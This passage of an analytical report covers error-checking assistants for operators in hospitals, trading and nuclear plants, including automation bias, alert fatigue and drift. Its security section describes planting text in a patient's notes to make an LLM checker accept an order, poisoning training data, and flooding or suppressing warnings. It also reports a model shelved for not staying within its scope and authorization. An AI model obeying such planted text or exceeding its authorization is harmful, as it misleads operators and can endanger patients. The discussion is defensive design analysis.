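An override is often correct. The warning may be a false alarm, or the doctor may know about the risk and have decided that the patient needs the drug anyway. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart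 damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes people make, even among those who dismiss warnings habitually.

The override rate can also hide useful responses. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, studied warnings at a Denver clinic about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with certain blood test results. The software ran for 17 weeks with its warnings hidden, then for 21 weeks with them visible. Clinicians went ahead with 91.7% of the orders that drew a visible warning, but they ordered the relevant blood test in 51% of these cases, compared with 39% when the warnings were hidden. They apparently chose to prescribe the drug and check that it was safe.

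When a test result was abnormal, clinicians abandoned 10.9% of orders when they saw the warning and 5.6% when it was hidden, so about half of the orders abandoned after a warning can't be attributed to it. The study wasn't randomized, and its sample of 163 charts was too small to show whether the warnings reduced adverse drug events.

Accepting a warning isn't always right either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 warnings from an emergency department and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose types of warning that doctors often overrode, so the percentage for all warnings may be higher. Doctors didn't override 182 of the warnings, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, since only 28 of the 382 were relevant.

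### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, displayed so many obscure messages that operators routinely dismissed them. According to *The Operator Interface*, some consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. After a less serious fault, the operator could press P to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had also been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

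*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An operator typed x for X-ray instead of e for electron, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. Her quick edit triggered a software fault that left some of the machine's settings unchanged, but the screen displayed "verified". When she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

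The machine classed this as a low-priority pause. Its dose display showed 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed P, as she normally did after a pause. Later simulations suggested the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. The same sequence of events in April killed a second patient.

Malfunction 54 was a process alarm, because it concerned the dose and not what the operator had typed. It appeared after the first burst of radiation, so even a clear message could only have stopped the operator from pressing P. Pressing P was reasonable given what she could see. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that the code meant the dose was either too high or too low, but the display showed a low dose and the machine treated the fault as low priority. Fewer nuisance messages would have helped, but somebody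 also needed to classify Malfunction 54 correctly.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. No lives were at stake, but two regulators investigated the case in detail. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but entered 58 million as the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion.

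The software displayed one pop-up listing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed that the remaining shares were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

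The trader had checked the size of the order, but a missing data feed had made one field misleading. The software should have multiplied the 58 million units by a price of about $7,684. It used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the figure the trader expected. Because of the same missing data, the warning about the basket's total size showed only a message that the software couldn't find the value.

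None of the 711 warnings was a false alarm, since the order was wrong. They were hard to use because the software gave separate warnings for each share and each limit, when the trader needed one message about the whole basket. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, so such a message should have been possible.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. The bank lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

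Afterwards Citigroup added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, a control its New York desk had used since 2013. It also cut the limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion order, but $4 billion is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader adds a zero to a $58 million order, the bank may still depend on the trader reading a soft warning.

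### Grading warnings by severity

One remedy is to interrupt operators only for serious errors and use a passive flag for the rest, as AI Consult does with its red and yellow warnings. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction rules. One graded its warnings by severity and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital didn't allow doctors to override those, so the 100% doesn't measure how persuasive the warnings were. Other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

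Grading is especially useful when warnings arrive faster than people can deal with them. In 2018, Citigroup's monitoring software didn't rank its alerts by the size of the trade, so staff worked through them in sequence. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff sent part of a large purchase to an exchange but didn't see the alert about the matching sale until the auction had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. Ranking also helped with the flood of process alarms in Amazu and colleagues' chemical plant experiment.

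The severity grades have to be right, though, because an operator who has learned to ignore yellow warnings will probably ignore a serious error marked yellow.

### Showing how likely an error is

Severity and likelihood are different. A tenfold overdose may be severe but unlikely, and a missing unit may be likely but harmless. The threshold rule uses both, so an assistant could estimate them separately. Suppose it could divide the 1,089 warnings in the first example like this:

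| Estimate | Warnings | Correct warnings | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably wrong | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Possibly wrong | 989 | 30 | 3% |

If it interrupted operators only for the first group and put a small mark beside the second, it would interrupt them 100 times instead of 1,089 and still draw attention to two-thirds of the errors it caught.

Just showing operators the likelihood may not help much. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave people a judgement about each case and an estimate of how certain it was. On its own, an aid this accurate could be right about 93% of the time if half of the cases contained signals. But people working with it performed poorly and used its help much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022)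 describes one possible reason, which is that people become more inclined to see a problem when an aid reports one, but adjust less than they should. It is probably better for the software to interrupt only when the likelihood is high enough than to show a percentage and expect a busy operator to weigh it correctly.

### Giving reasons

A warning that gives a reason can be quicker to check. The Denver warnings named the drug and the test result, whereas "Malfunction 54" gave the operator nothing to check. A warning can also suggest a correction. Liu and colleagues tested MedGuard, software that flags a drug if none of the patient's recorded diagnoses explains it and suggests a diagnosis that would. At a Taiwanese hospital in 2023, it flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted a suggestion or made a change in 57% of the flagged cases.

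Doctors accepted MedGuard's suggestions at a high rate, but the rate fell from 72% to 51% during the year. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors who joined later may have found the suggestions less useful. Acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology. A doctor could also add the suggested diagnosis just to clear the warning, which would improve the record without making the prescription safer. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for MedGuard's developer.

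Software can also prompt operators for a reason when they override a warning. The reasons could help designers find bad rules, but people in a hurry may not give any. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of warnings had no recorded reason for the override.

### Removing warnings that operators always override

A high override rate alone doesn't show whether a warning is useless or whether people have learned to dismiss an important one. The low relevance of the emergency department's warnings supports deleting those that operators override nearly every time. But in the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often disagreed with overrides of warnings about drug allergies, which can be fatal. Filtering can also hide important warnings. During the 2022 trading error, software used by one of Citigroup's monitoring teams filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

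A safer method is to review a random sample of the overridden warnings and count how many were right. If none of 300 was right, the true share of correct warnings is probably below 1%, which would justify removing the warning if the threshold F / (F + M) is 1%. For an error so harmful that the threshold is 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases with no correct warning. This method works well for common nuisances, but reviewers can seldom use it to decide whether to remove a warning about a rare and deadly error.

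## Do operators check less carefully once an assistant is watching?

An assistant that is usually right can make operators less careful. When it gives no warning, they may miss an error they would have noticed on their own. They may also change a correct input because the assistant flagged it. After months of working with the assistant, they may become worse at finding errors without it. Most experiments measure only one of these effects, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

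Psychologists use two overlapping terms for over-reliance on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it doesn't flag, despite other available evidence. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its record warrants. Some researchers distinguish the two by how the automation fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

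### Missing what the computer misses

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both kinds of failure with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

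Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, gives the average scores:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
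| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is calculated from the other scores in its column. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Across all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The published article's abstract says that the students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. If the aid had failed on about 20% of events and the students had trusted it just as much, the two groups would have done equally well.

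On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today (2000) described a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

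Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Looking less often at something a machine already monitors can be sensible if the operator uses the time well. But in Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid were no better at following the target with the joystick than those without it, so any attention they saved didn't improve that task.

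### When an assistant does net harm

An assistant does net harm if it leaves more inputs wrong than the operator would have left alone. With the assistant, the share of inputs left wrong is

e′(1 − hc) + (1 − e′)fw

where

- e′ is the operator's error rate with the assistant present, before it gives any warning
- h is its hit rate, the share of wrong inputs it flags
- c is the chance that the operator heeds a true warning and corrects the input
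- f is its false alarm rate, the share of correct inputs it flags
- w is the chance that a false alarm leads the operator to spoil a correct input.

The first part of the formula counts errors that nobody corrects, and the second counts new errors that the assistant causes. The assistant does net harm when their sum exceeds e, the operator's error rate without the assistant.

Suppose the assistant flags 80% of errors (h = 0.8), the operator corrects 80% of those (c = 0.8), and false alarms never cause new errors. Then 64% of errors are corrected and 36% remain. The operator's own error rate would have to rise by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, to cancel the benefit.

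An increase of that size is possible if operators normally catch most of their own errors. Suppose an operator mistypes 100 entries and would usually notice 70 of them before submitting, which leaves 30. If the operator relies on the assistant instead of checking, all 100 errors reach it. The assistant and operator then correct 64 and leave 36, six more than before. In general, an assistant that completely replaces the operator's own checking leaves more errors uncorrected if the operator used to catch a larger share of them than hc.

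The margin also shrinks if operators ignore good warnings. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians fully followed 19.5% of red warnings. If c were 0.195 and h were still 0.8, an increase of only about 20% in the clinicians' own errors would cancel the benefit. If c were 0.768, which also counts the advice they partly followed, their errors would have to rise to 2.6 times their original level. The true value of c is presumably between the two, depending on how much of the advice a clinician has to follow to fix the error.

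The formula assumes that the assistant catches the operator's additional errors as often as the original ones, which may be too generous. Suppose an operator makes five errors in 1,000 inputs, of which four are gross slips that the assistant always flags and one is a plausible mistake that it never flags. If c is 0.8, 1.8 errors remain. But if the operator starts relying on the assistant and makes 4.2 plausible mistakes instead of one, five errors remain. The benefit is gone even though the operator's total error rate is only 1.6 times what it was, because the assistant can't detect any of the additional errors.

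False alarms can cancel the assistant's benefit even if operators check as carefully as before. In the last section's example, the assistant flags 90 wrong inputs and gives 999 false alarms. If operators heed 80% of the true warnings, they correct 72 errors. But if they also respond to about 7% of the false alarms by changing a correct input to a wrong one, they introduce 72 new errors, as many as they corrected.

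Operators are unlikely to replace a correct input with a wrong one when they know exactly what they meant to enter. Someone who intended a flow of 40 and sees 40 on the screen has little reason to change it, but a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis is easier to talk out of the right answer.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial of how wrong LLM advice affects doctors. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

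*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the results, reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average with sound advice and 73.3% with some flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

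These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice got only about 62% of the other three diagnoses right. But every physician could consult GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in an earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below its level without AI, while correct advice greatly improved it.

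Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

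A real assistant would probably be wrong less often than the ones in these experiments, so it would mislead people less often. But people who rarely see it fail may also be less suspicious of it, which could make them more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

The form of the advice also affects how often people follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed an LLM's wrong diagnosis 25 to 31% of the time when it gave an ordinary answer, and its wrong first choice 63 to 80% of the time when it listed possible diagnoses. A list may look as if the LLM has carefully ruled out other diagnoses, even when it omits the right one.

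### Is a checker safer than an adviser?

The doctors in the experiments could see the advice before they settled on an answer. A checking assistant responds after the operator has decided. A wrong objection should then be less persuasive, because the operator already has some reasons for the decision. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, by contrast, physicians received suggestions while they were still gathering information, and the study found signs of over-reliance.

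But deciding first doesn't remove the danger. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors overall. That study is closer to input checking than the tests of diagnostic advice are. At the Kenyan clinics in 2024, harmful advice from the LLM often ended up in the final record. Clinicians had to ask for feedback at the time, which may have made them more willing to accept it, and some might have made the same decision without it.

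The timing of a check doesn't protect operators from missing an error that the checker doesn't flag. It might even make them more likely to miss one, because an operator who knows that a check is coming has less reason to reread the entry. An assistant also accepts nearly every input, so operators get used to treating the absence of a warning as approval. Penda's green tick may strengthen this habit, because clinicians can take it as permission to continue.

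The events that the aid failed to announce in Skitka's experiment are the closest laboratory equivalent to mistaken inputs that an assistant fails to flag. But those students were watching for events they hadn't caused, whereas an operator has to think about an input at least once to enter it, so it would be a mistake to expect the same jump from 3% to 41% when an assistant checks what people type.

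### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

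A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decrease. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the endoscopists had used AI, in a model that adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

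Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance might partly explain it. An endoscopist who is used to seeing suspicious areas marked might search less actively when no marks appear, while still knowing how to recognize an adenoma. The study can't distinguish this habit from a loss of skill, though three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

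The study also can't rule out other causes, because every endoscopist had used AI by the second period, leaving no group without AI to show what else had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

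The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. It matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, but only 19 endoscopists performed them. If a few of those doctors did worse than usual for three months, that could have produced much of the decrease.

Other research suggests the opposite. An editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues summed up the findings in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial by Norwegian researchers, still describes the evidence as scarce. It also notes that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned how much the software improves detection even while it is on.

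The Polish result is therefore a good reason to monitor operators' skills, but weak evidence that assistants damage those skills. It is even weaker evidence about assistants that check inputs, because the colonoscopy software helps doctors search an image and doesn't review a decision they have made.

### Can warnings teach operators?

A checker might also make operators more careful, because it responds soon after a specific error, while the operator still remembers why they made it, and a good warning explains what was wrong. If e′ falls, operators make fewer errors even on inputs that draw no warning. With h and c both at 0.8, for example, a 25% fall in the operator's own errors would reduce the errors that remain from 36% of the original number to 27%.

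In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The comparison was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

The fall in red warnings at Penda's clinics may also reflect learning, but it doesn't show whether clinicians became more careful in general, because the software counted only the errors it could detect. Clinicians might have learned to avoid those errors while paying less attention to everything else. To find out, independent reviewers would have to look for all kinds of errors in what clinicians enter before seeing any warning.

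A hospital or utility could also switch the assistant off for some shifts and compare operators who have used it for months with operators who haven't. This measures the operators' skill if they know the assistant is off, and also how much they rely on it to warn them about mistakes if they don't know. But an operator who takes the lack of a warning as approval could harm a patient, so tests in which operators don't know the assistant is off should take place in a simulator.

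### Reducing over-reliance

Telling operators to check for themselves did little in a second experiment by Skitka. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and also told some about the errors people tend to make with such aids. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

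Students who learned about the typical errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students who learned only that they could verify the instructions. Neither simply requiring students to verify nor showing the on-screen prompt made a significant difference. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. If a system requires a second person to approve a suspicious input, that person may rely on the assistant too. However, the co-pilots in this experiment were also doing multiplication problems, and a colleague whose only task is to examine one input might do better.

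Asking people to commit to an answer before they see an AI's suggestion has more support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted a suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. With a checking assistant, the operator already enters a value before the assistant responds. But people may defend an answer once they have given it, so the order that helps operators keep a correct input can also make them slower to accept a true warning.

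Regular practice without the assistant might preserve operators' skill and attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator as well established in experiments. For an input checker, this would mean turning off the warnings for a while. If a team makes 1,000 errors a year and the assistant normally gets 64% of them corrected, turning it off for one shift in 20 would leave about 32 more errors uncorrected. Practice in a simulator avoids these extra errors, although people may be more alert there than on an ordinary night shift.

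Another possibility is to plant errors. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether nuclear operators who spend years only monitoring and reviewing will still be able to intervene. He suggests as a "wild idea" that an LLM could give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to evaluate all of it. He presents no test of this and concedes that it may be too wild.

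Planting false warnings in a working control room would add to the "cry wolf" effect and could lead an operator to change a correct input to a wrong one. It would also train the wrong habit, because operators need practice at noticing errors when the assistant gives no warning. A safer exercise would be to put wrong inputs that the assistant accepts into a simulator, see whether operators find them, and then show the operators any they missed.

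Designers can also make it clearer how far to trust the assistant. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, yellow or green light with an accuracy rating that averaged the scores of three other LLMs.

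Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings also gave physicians a second opinion on each case, and may have worked by pointing out bad recommendations rather than by making physicians more careful. They would not help with an error that all the models share.

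A checking assistant could show more directly what it has checked. A green tick beside a drug order may look like approval of the whole order when the software has compared only the dose with the patient's weight. With the message "dose checked for weight, kidney function not checked", the doctor would know what still needs attention. Doctors would soon stop reading the message if it appeared beside every order, so the software should make it prominent only when it has skipped a check it normally performs, for example because a laboratory result is missing.

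## How far can the assistant itself be trusted?

How much an operator can safely rely on an assistant depends on how often it is wrong. Developers can measure the error rate before release, but it may change as the plant or hospital changes.

### When practice or equipment changes

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), describes two kinds of drift. Data drift occurs when the data a model receives in use no longer resemble its training data, and model drift occurs when the relationships it learned no longer hold.

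Suppose engineers replace the machine in the cooling water example with a larger one, so that correct settings average 55 litres a minute instead of 40, with the same spread. The outlier detector still warns about settings of 25 or lower and 55 or higher, so it now gives false alarms for about half of the correct settings. It also accepts a setting of 40, which may be too low to keep the new machine cool.

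Engineers can retrain the detector for a new machine, but on the day of the change they have no records of correct settings for it. Until they have enough, the manufacturer's fixed limits would probably work better than the detector. The regulators also warn that a retrained model may pick up new biases or fit accidental details of the new data.

Some models keep learning from the data they encounter in use, which might keep them up to date, but their developers would have to show that every change the model could make to itself is safe. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases. A fixed model goes out of date, but engineers know which version they tested. A hospital that uses another company's LLM may lose even that assurance if the company updates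 the model.

### From Taiwan to Boston

When a model moves to a new site, practice and equipment can change all at once. *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2021) took a model built from 1.34 billion outpatient prescriptions in Taiwan and tested it at two teaching hospitals in Boston. The model learns how strongly each drug is associated with each diagnosis and with other drugs, separately for each sex and five-year age group. It flags a prescription if nothing else in it explains one of the drugs.

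Two physicians reviewed 300 prescriptions that the model had flagged and 300 that it had accepted. After dropping four because a reviewer was unsure, they found an unexplained drug in 232 of the remaining 596. The researchers also tested a model built only from Boston prescriptions and a hybrid. For each pairing, the hybrid used the value from whichever country's data contained that pairing more often. These are the results at the standard threshold:

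| Source of the model | Unexplained prescriptions flagged | Explained prescriptions accepted | Share of warnings that were right | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 88% | 74% | 68% | 79% |
| Boston | 81% | 75% | 67% | 77% |
| Both | 76% | 91% | 84% | 85% |

The Taiwanese model was right about 75 to 79% of the time in Boston across all the thresholds tested, compared with more than 80% at five Taiwanese hospitals. This drop is fairly small, although the test sets differed. The Boston model did no better, perhaps because it was trained on only 607,572 prescriptions.

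The 88% is probably far too optimistic for everyday use, because the model had flagged half of the prescriptions in the test set. About 10% of the prescriptions it accepted contained an unexplained drug. If the model flagged one prescription in ten at a working clinic, then out of 1,000 prescriptions it would correctly flag 68 and miss about 90, catching about 43% of those with an unexplained drug. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their test set may exaggerate performance.

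Many of these prescriptions may also have been right, since a drug can look unexplained when nobody recorded the diagnosis. The reviewers judged that only 27 of the 232 could cause serious harm.

### Learning bad habits

Adding the Boston data removed 62 of the Taiwanese model's false alarms, but it also removed 27 correct warnings. Opioid painkillers were the most common type of drug in both groups, appearing in 18 of the false alarms and nine of the correct warnings. Chin and colleagues attribute this to differences in how doctors in the two countries prescribe opioids.

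The hybrid model apparently learned from the Boston records to treat opioids as normal in more situations. This was useful when the prescription was justified, but in nine cases the reviewers thought the prescription was unjustified. Adapting a model to local practice can therefore make its warnings more accurate, but it can also stop the model from flagging bad practices that are common locally.

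Training on labelled errors doesn't necessarily avoid this. Hêche and colleagues point out that the routine reviews that supply many of the labels also miss some errors. Retraining can then entrench those errors, as it could have done with the doubled treatment times in Panama, so somebody has to check a sample of the accepted inputs independently.

### Emergencies, false reasons and late answers

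False alarms about unusual but correct inputs, like the flow of 70, may come in bursts during an emergency. If the assistant then flags 40% of correct inputs, an operator who enters 50 correct inputs in ten minutes will get about 20 false alarms, or one every 30 seconds.

When the plant leaves the conditions in which developers tested the assistant, the assistant could instead switch to a few checks that hold in any situation, such as whether a pump is within its physical limits. A conventional signal, such as an automatic reactor shutdown, could trigger the switch, so the model doesn't have to detect when it is outside tested conditions. The display must make the change obvious, or operators may believe the usual checks are still running. The regulators suggest that AI systems may need to show how uncertain they are and raise an alarm when their performance becomes questionable.

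An LLM can also give a false reason for a warning. In the second Kenyan study, for example, reviewers judged 4.2% of the red warnings unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Bye treats this as an important difference between LLMs and other learned models. Engineers can, to some extent, validate that those other models give the same output for the same input. Ordinary software can check that a sentence quoted in a warning appears in the patient's record, but not easily whether it supports the warning.

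The LLM may also respond too late, especially if many people use it at once in an emergency. If the screen stays blank while the LLM is working, the operator can't tell whether an input has passed or hasn't been checked yet. A "not checked yet" label would avoid this. Late warnings should also name the value they refer to. If an operator types 400, corrects it to 40 and then gets a warning about "this setting", they might change the correct value.

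### When the assistant shares the operator's error

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two protections at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that this can happen when a sensor and the guard that checks it depend on similar input data. A checking assistant has the same weakness if it gets its information from the source that misled the operator.

If 20 of 100 wrong inputs result from a faulty sensor that the assistant also uses, and the assistant catches none of those 20 but 90% of the other 80, it misses 28 errors. A better model that caught 99% of the other 80 would still miss about 21 in total. Better data from a separate sensor would help more, since an assistant that caught 90% of all 100 errors would miss only 10.

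A second sensor will sometimes disagree with the first when the operator's input is right, which adds false alarms. When the sensors disagree, the assistant should report that, since it can't tell which one has failed. This also directs the operator to the real problem.

Common-cause failure can also come from the AI. If a doctor uses an LLM to draft an order and the same LLM checks it, a gap in the model's knowledge may affect both steps. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an engineer in telecommunications argues that AI-generated code and the guardrails around it should come from separate AI systems. He compares this to the rule that developers shouldn't test their own work. A different LLM might still share some of the first one's errors if both learned from similar text.

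The regulators point out that common-cause failures can also affect several reactors that use the same AI. One faulty update could weaken the checks at all of them on the same day.

### Falsified data and misleading text

An attacker can use an assistant against its operator without touching the controls. Falsified sensor readings can make a dangerous input look normal, or make a correct input look wrong so that the assistant persuades the operator to change it. Altering the assistant's training data may have the same effect more slowly.

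An attacker can also target the warnings. Operators may take silence for approval if the attacker suppresses them, and may dismiss a true warning if the attacker floods the screen with false ones.

LLMs can also mistake text in the record they are checking for instructions, because they receive both as text. A sentence planted in a patient's notes could act as an instruction to accept an order. Even a note written in good faith can mislead the LLM, for example if somebody copies an old statement that a pharmacist has approved the dose. Fixed limits should therefore be checked separately from the LLM, so that nothing in the record can switch them off.

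The assistant also needs data from the control system, which may require a new network connection and give attackers another way in. Bye writes that nuclear plants have no direct link between their administrative and control systems, though there may be a weak one. He adds that an LLM that searches old incident reports for engineers raises few regulatory concerns, but would need much closer scrutiny if somebody used it to give control-room operators live advice.

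### Why read-only access limits the damage

With read-only access, the assistant can receive the operator's inputs and the plant's readings but can't send commands. An attacker who takes it over could still mislead operators or steal data, but couldn't use it to open a valve. The network has to enforce this restriction. An instruction telling an LLM not to send commands is much weaker protection, because misleading text might override it.

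General-purpose models that can operate other software don't always keep to their assigned role. OpenAI shelved one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, according to a Reuters report published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

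An assistant that can hold inputs needs more than read-only access. Holding an input may prevent a serious error, but the assistant, or anyone who takes control of it, could also block correct inputs. Operators therefore need a way to release held inputs even if the assistant fails.

### Shadow mode, planted errors and monitoring

Running an assistant in shadow mode gives a realistic estimate of its false alarm rate, because the test uses the site's own equipment, habits and base rate of errors. The test can't show how operators will respond to the warnings.

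To find errors the assistant missed, reviewers also have to examine a random sample of the inputs that drew no warning. If one input in 1,000 is wrong and the assistant catches 90% of the errors, only about one in 10,000 of the remaining inputs is wrong. A reviewer who checked 3,000 of them would probably find none.

Hiding warnings can also do harm. In the first Kenyan study, a patient died after AI Consult, running in shadow mode, produced several red warnings that the clinician never saw. A site could reduce this risk by having someone review the most serious warnings immediately, although the test would then not be entirely hidden.

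Testers can measure misses with less work by planting errors. They put wrong inputs into copies of real records, away from the live system, and count how many the assistant flags. They should report the results for each type of error separately, because an assistant that catches 300 doses with an extra zero may still miss a plausible dose meant for another patient. The method covers only errors that the testers thought of.

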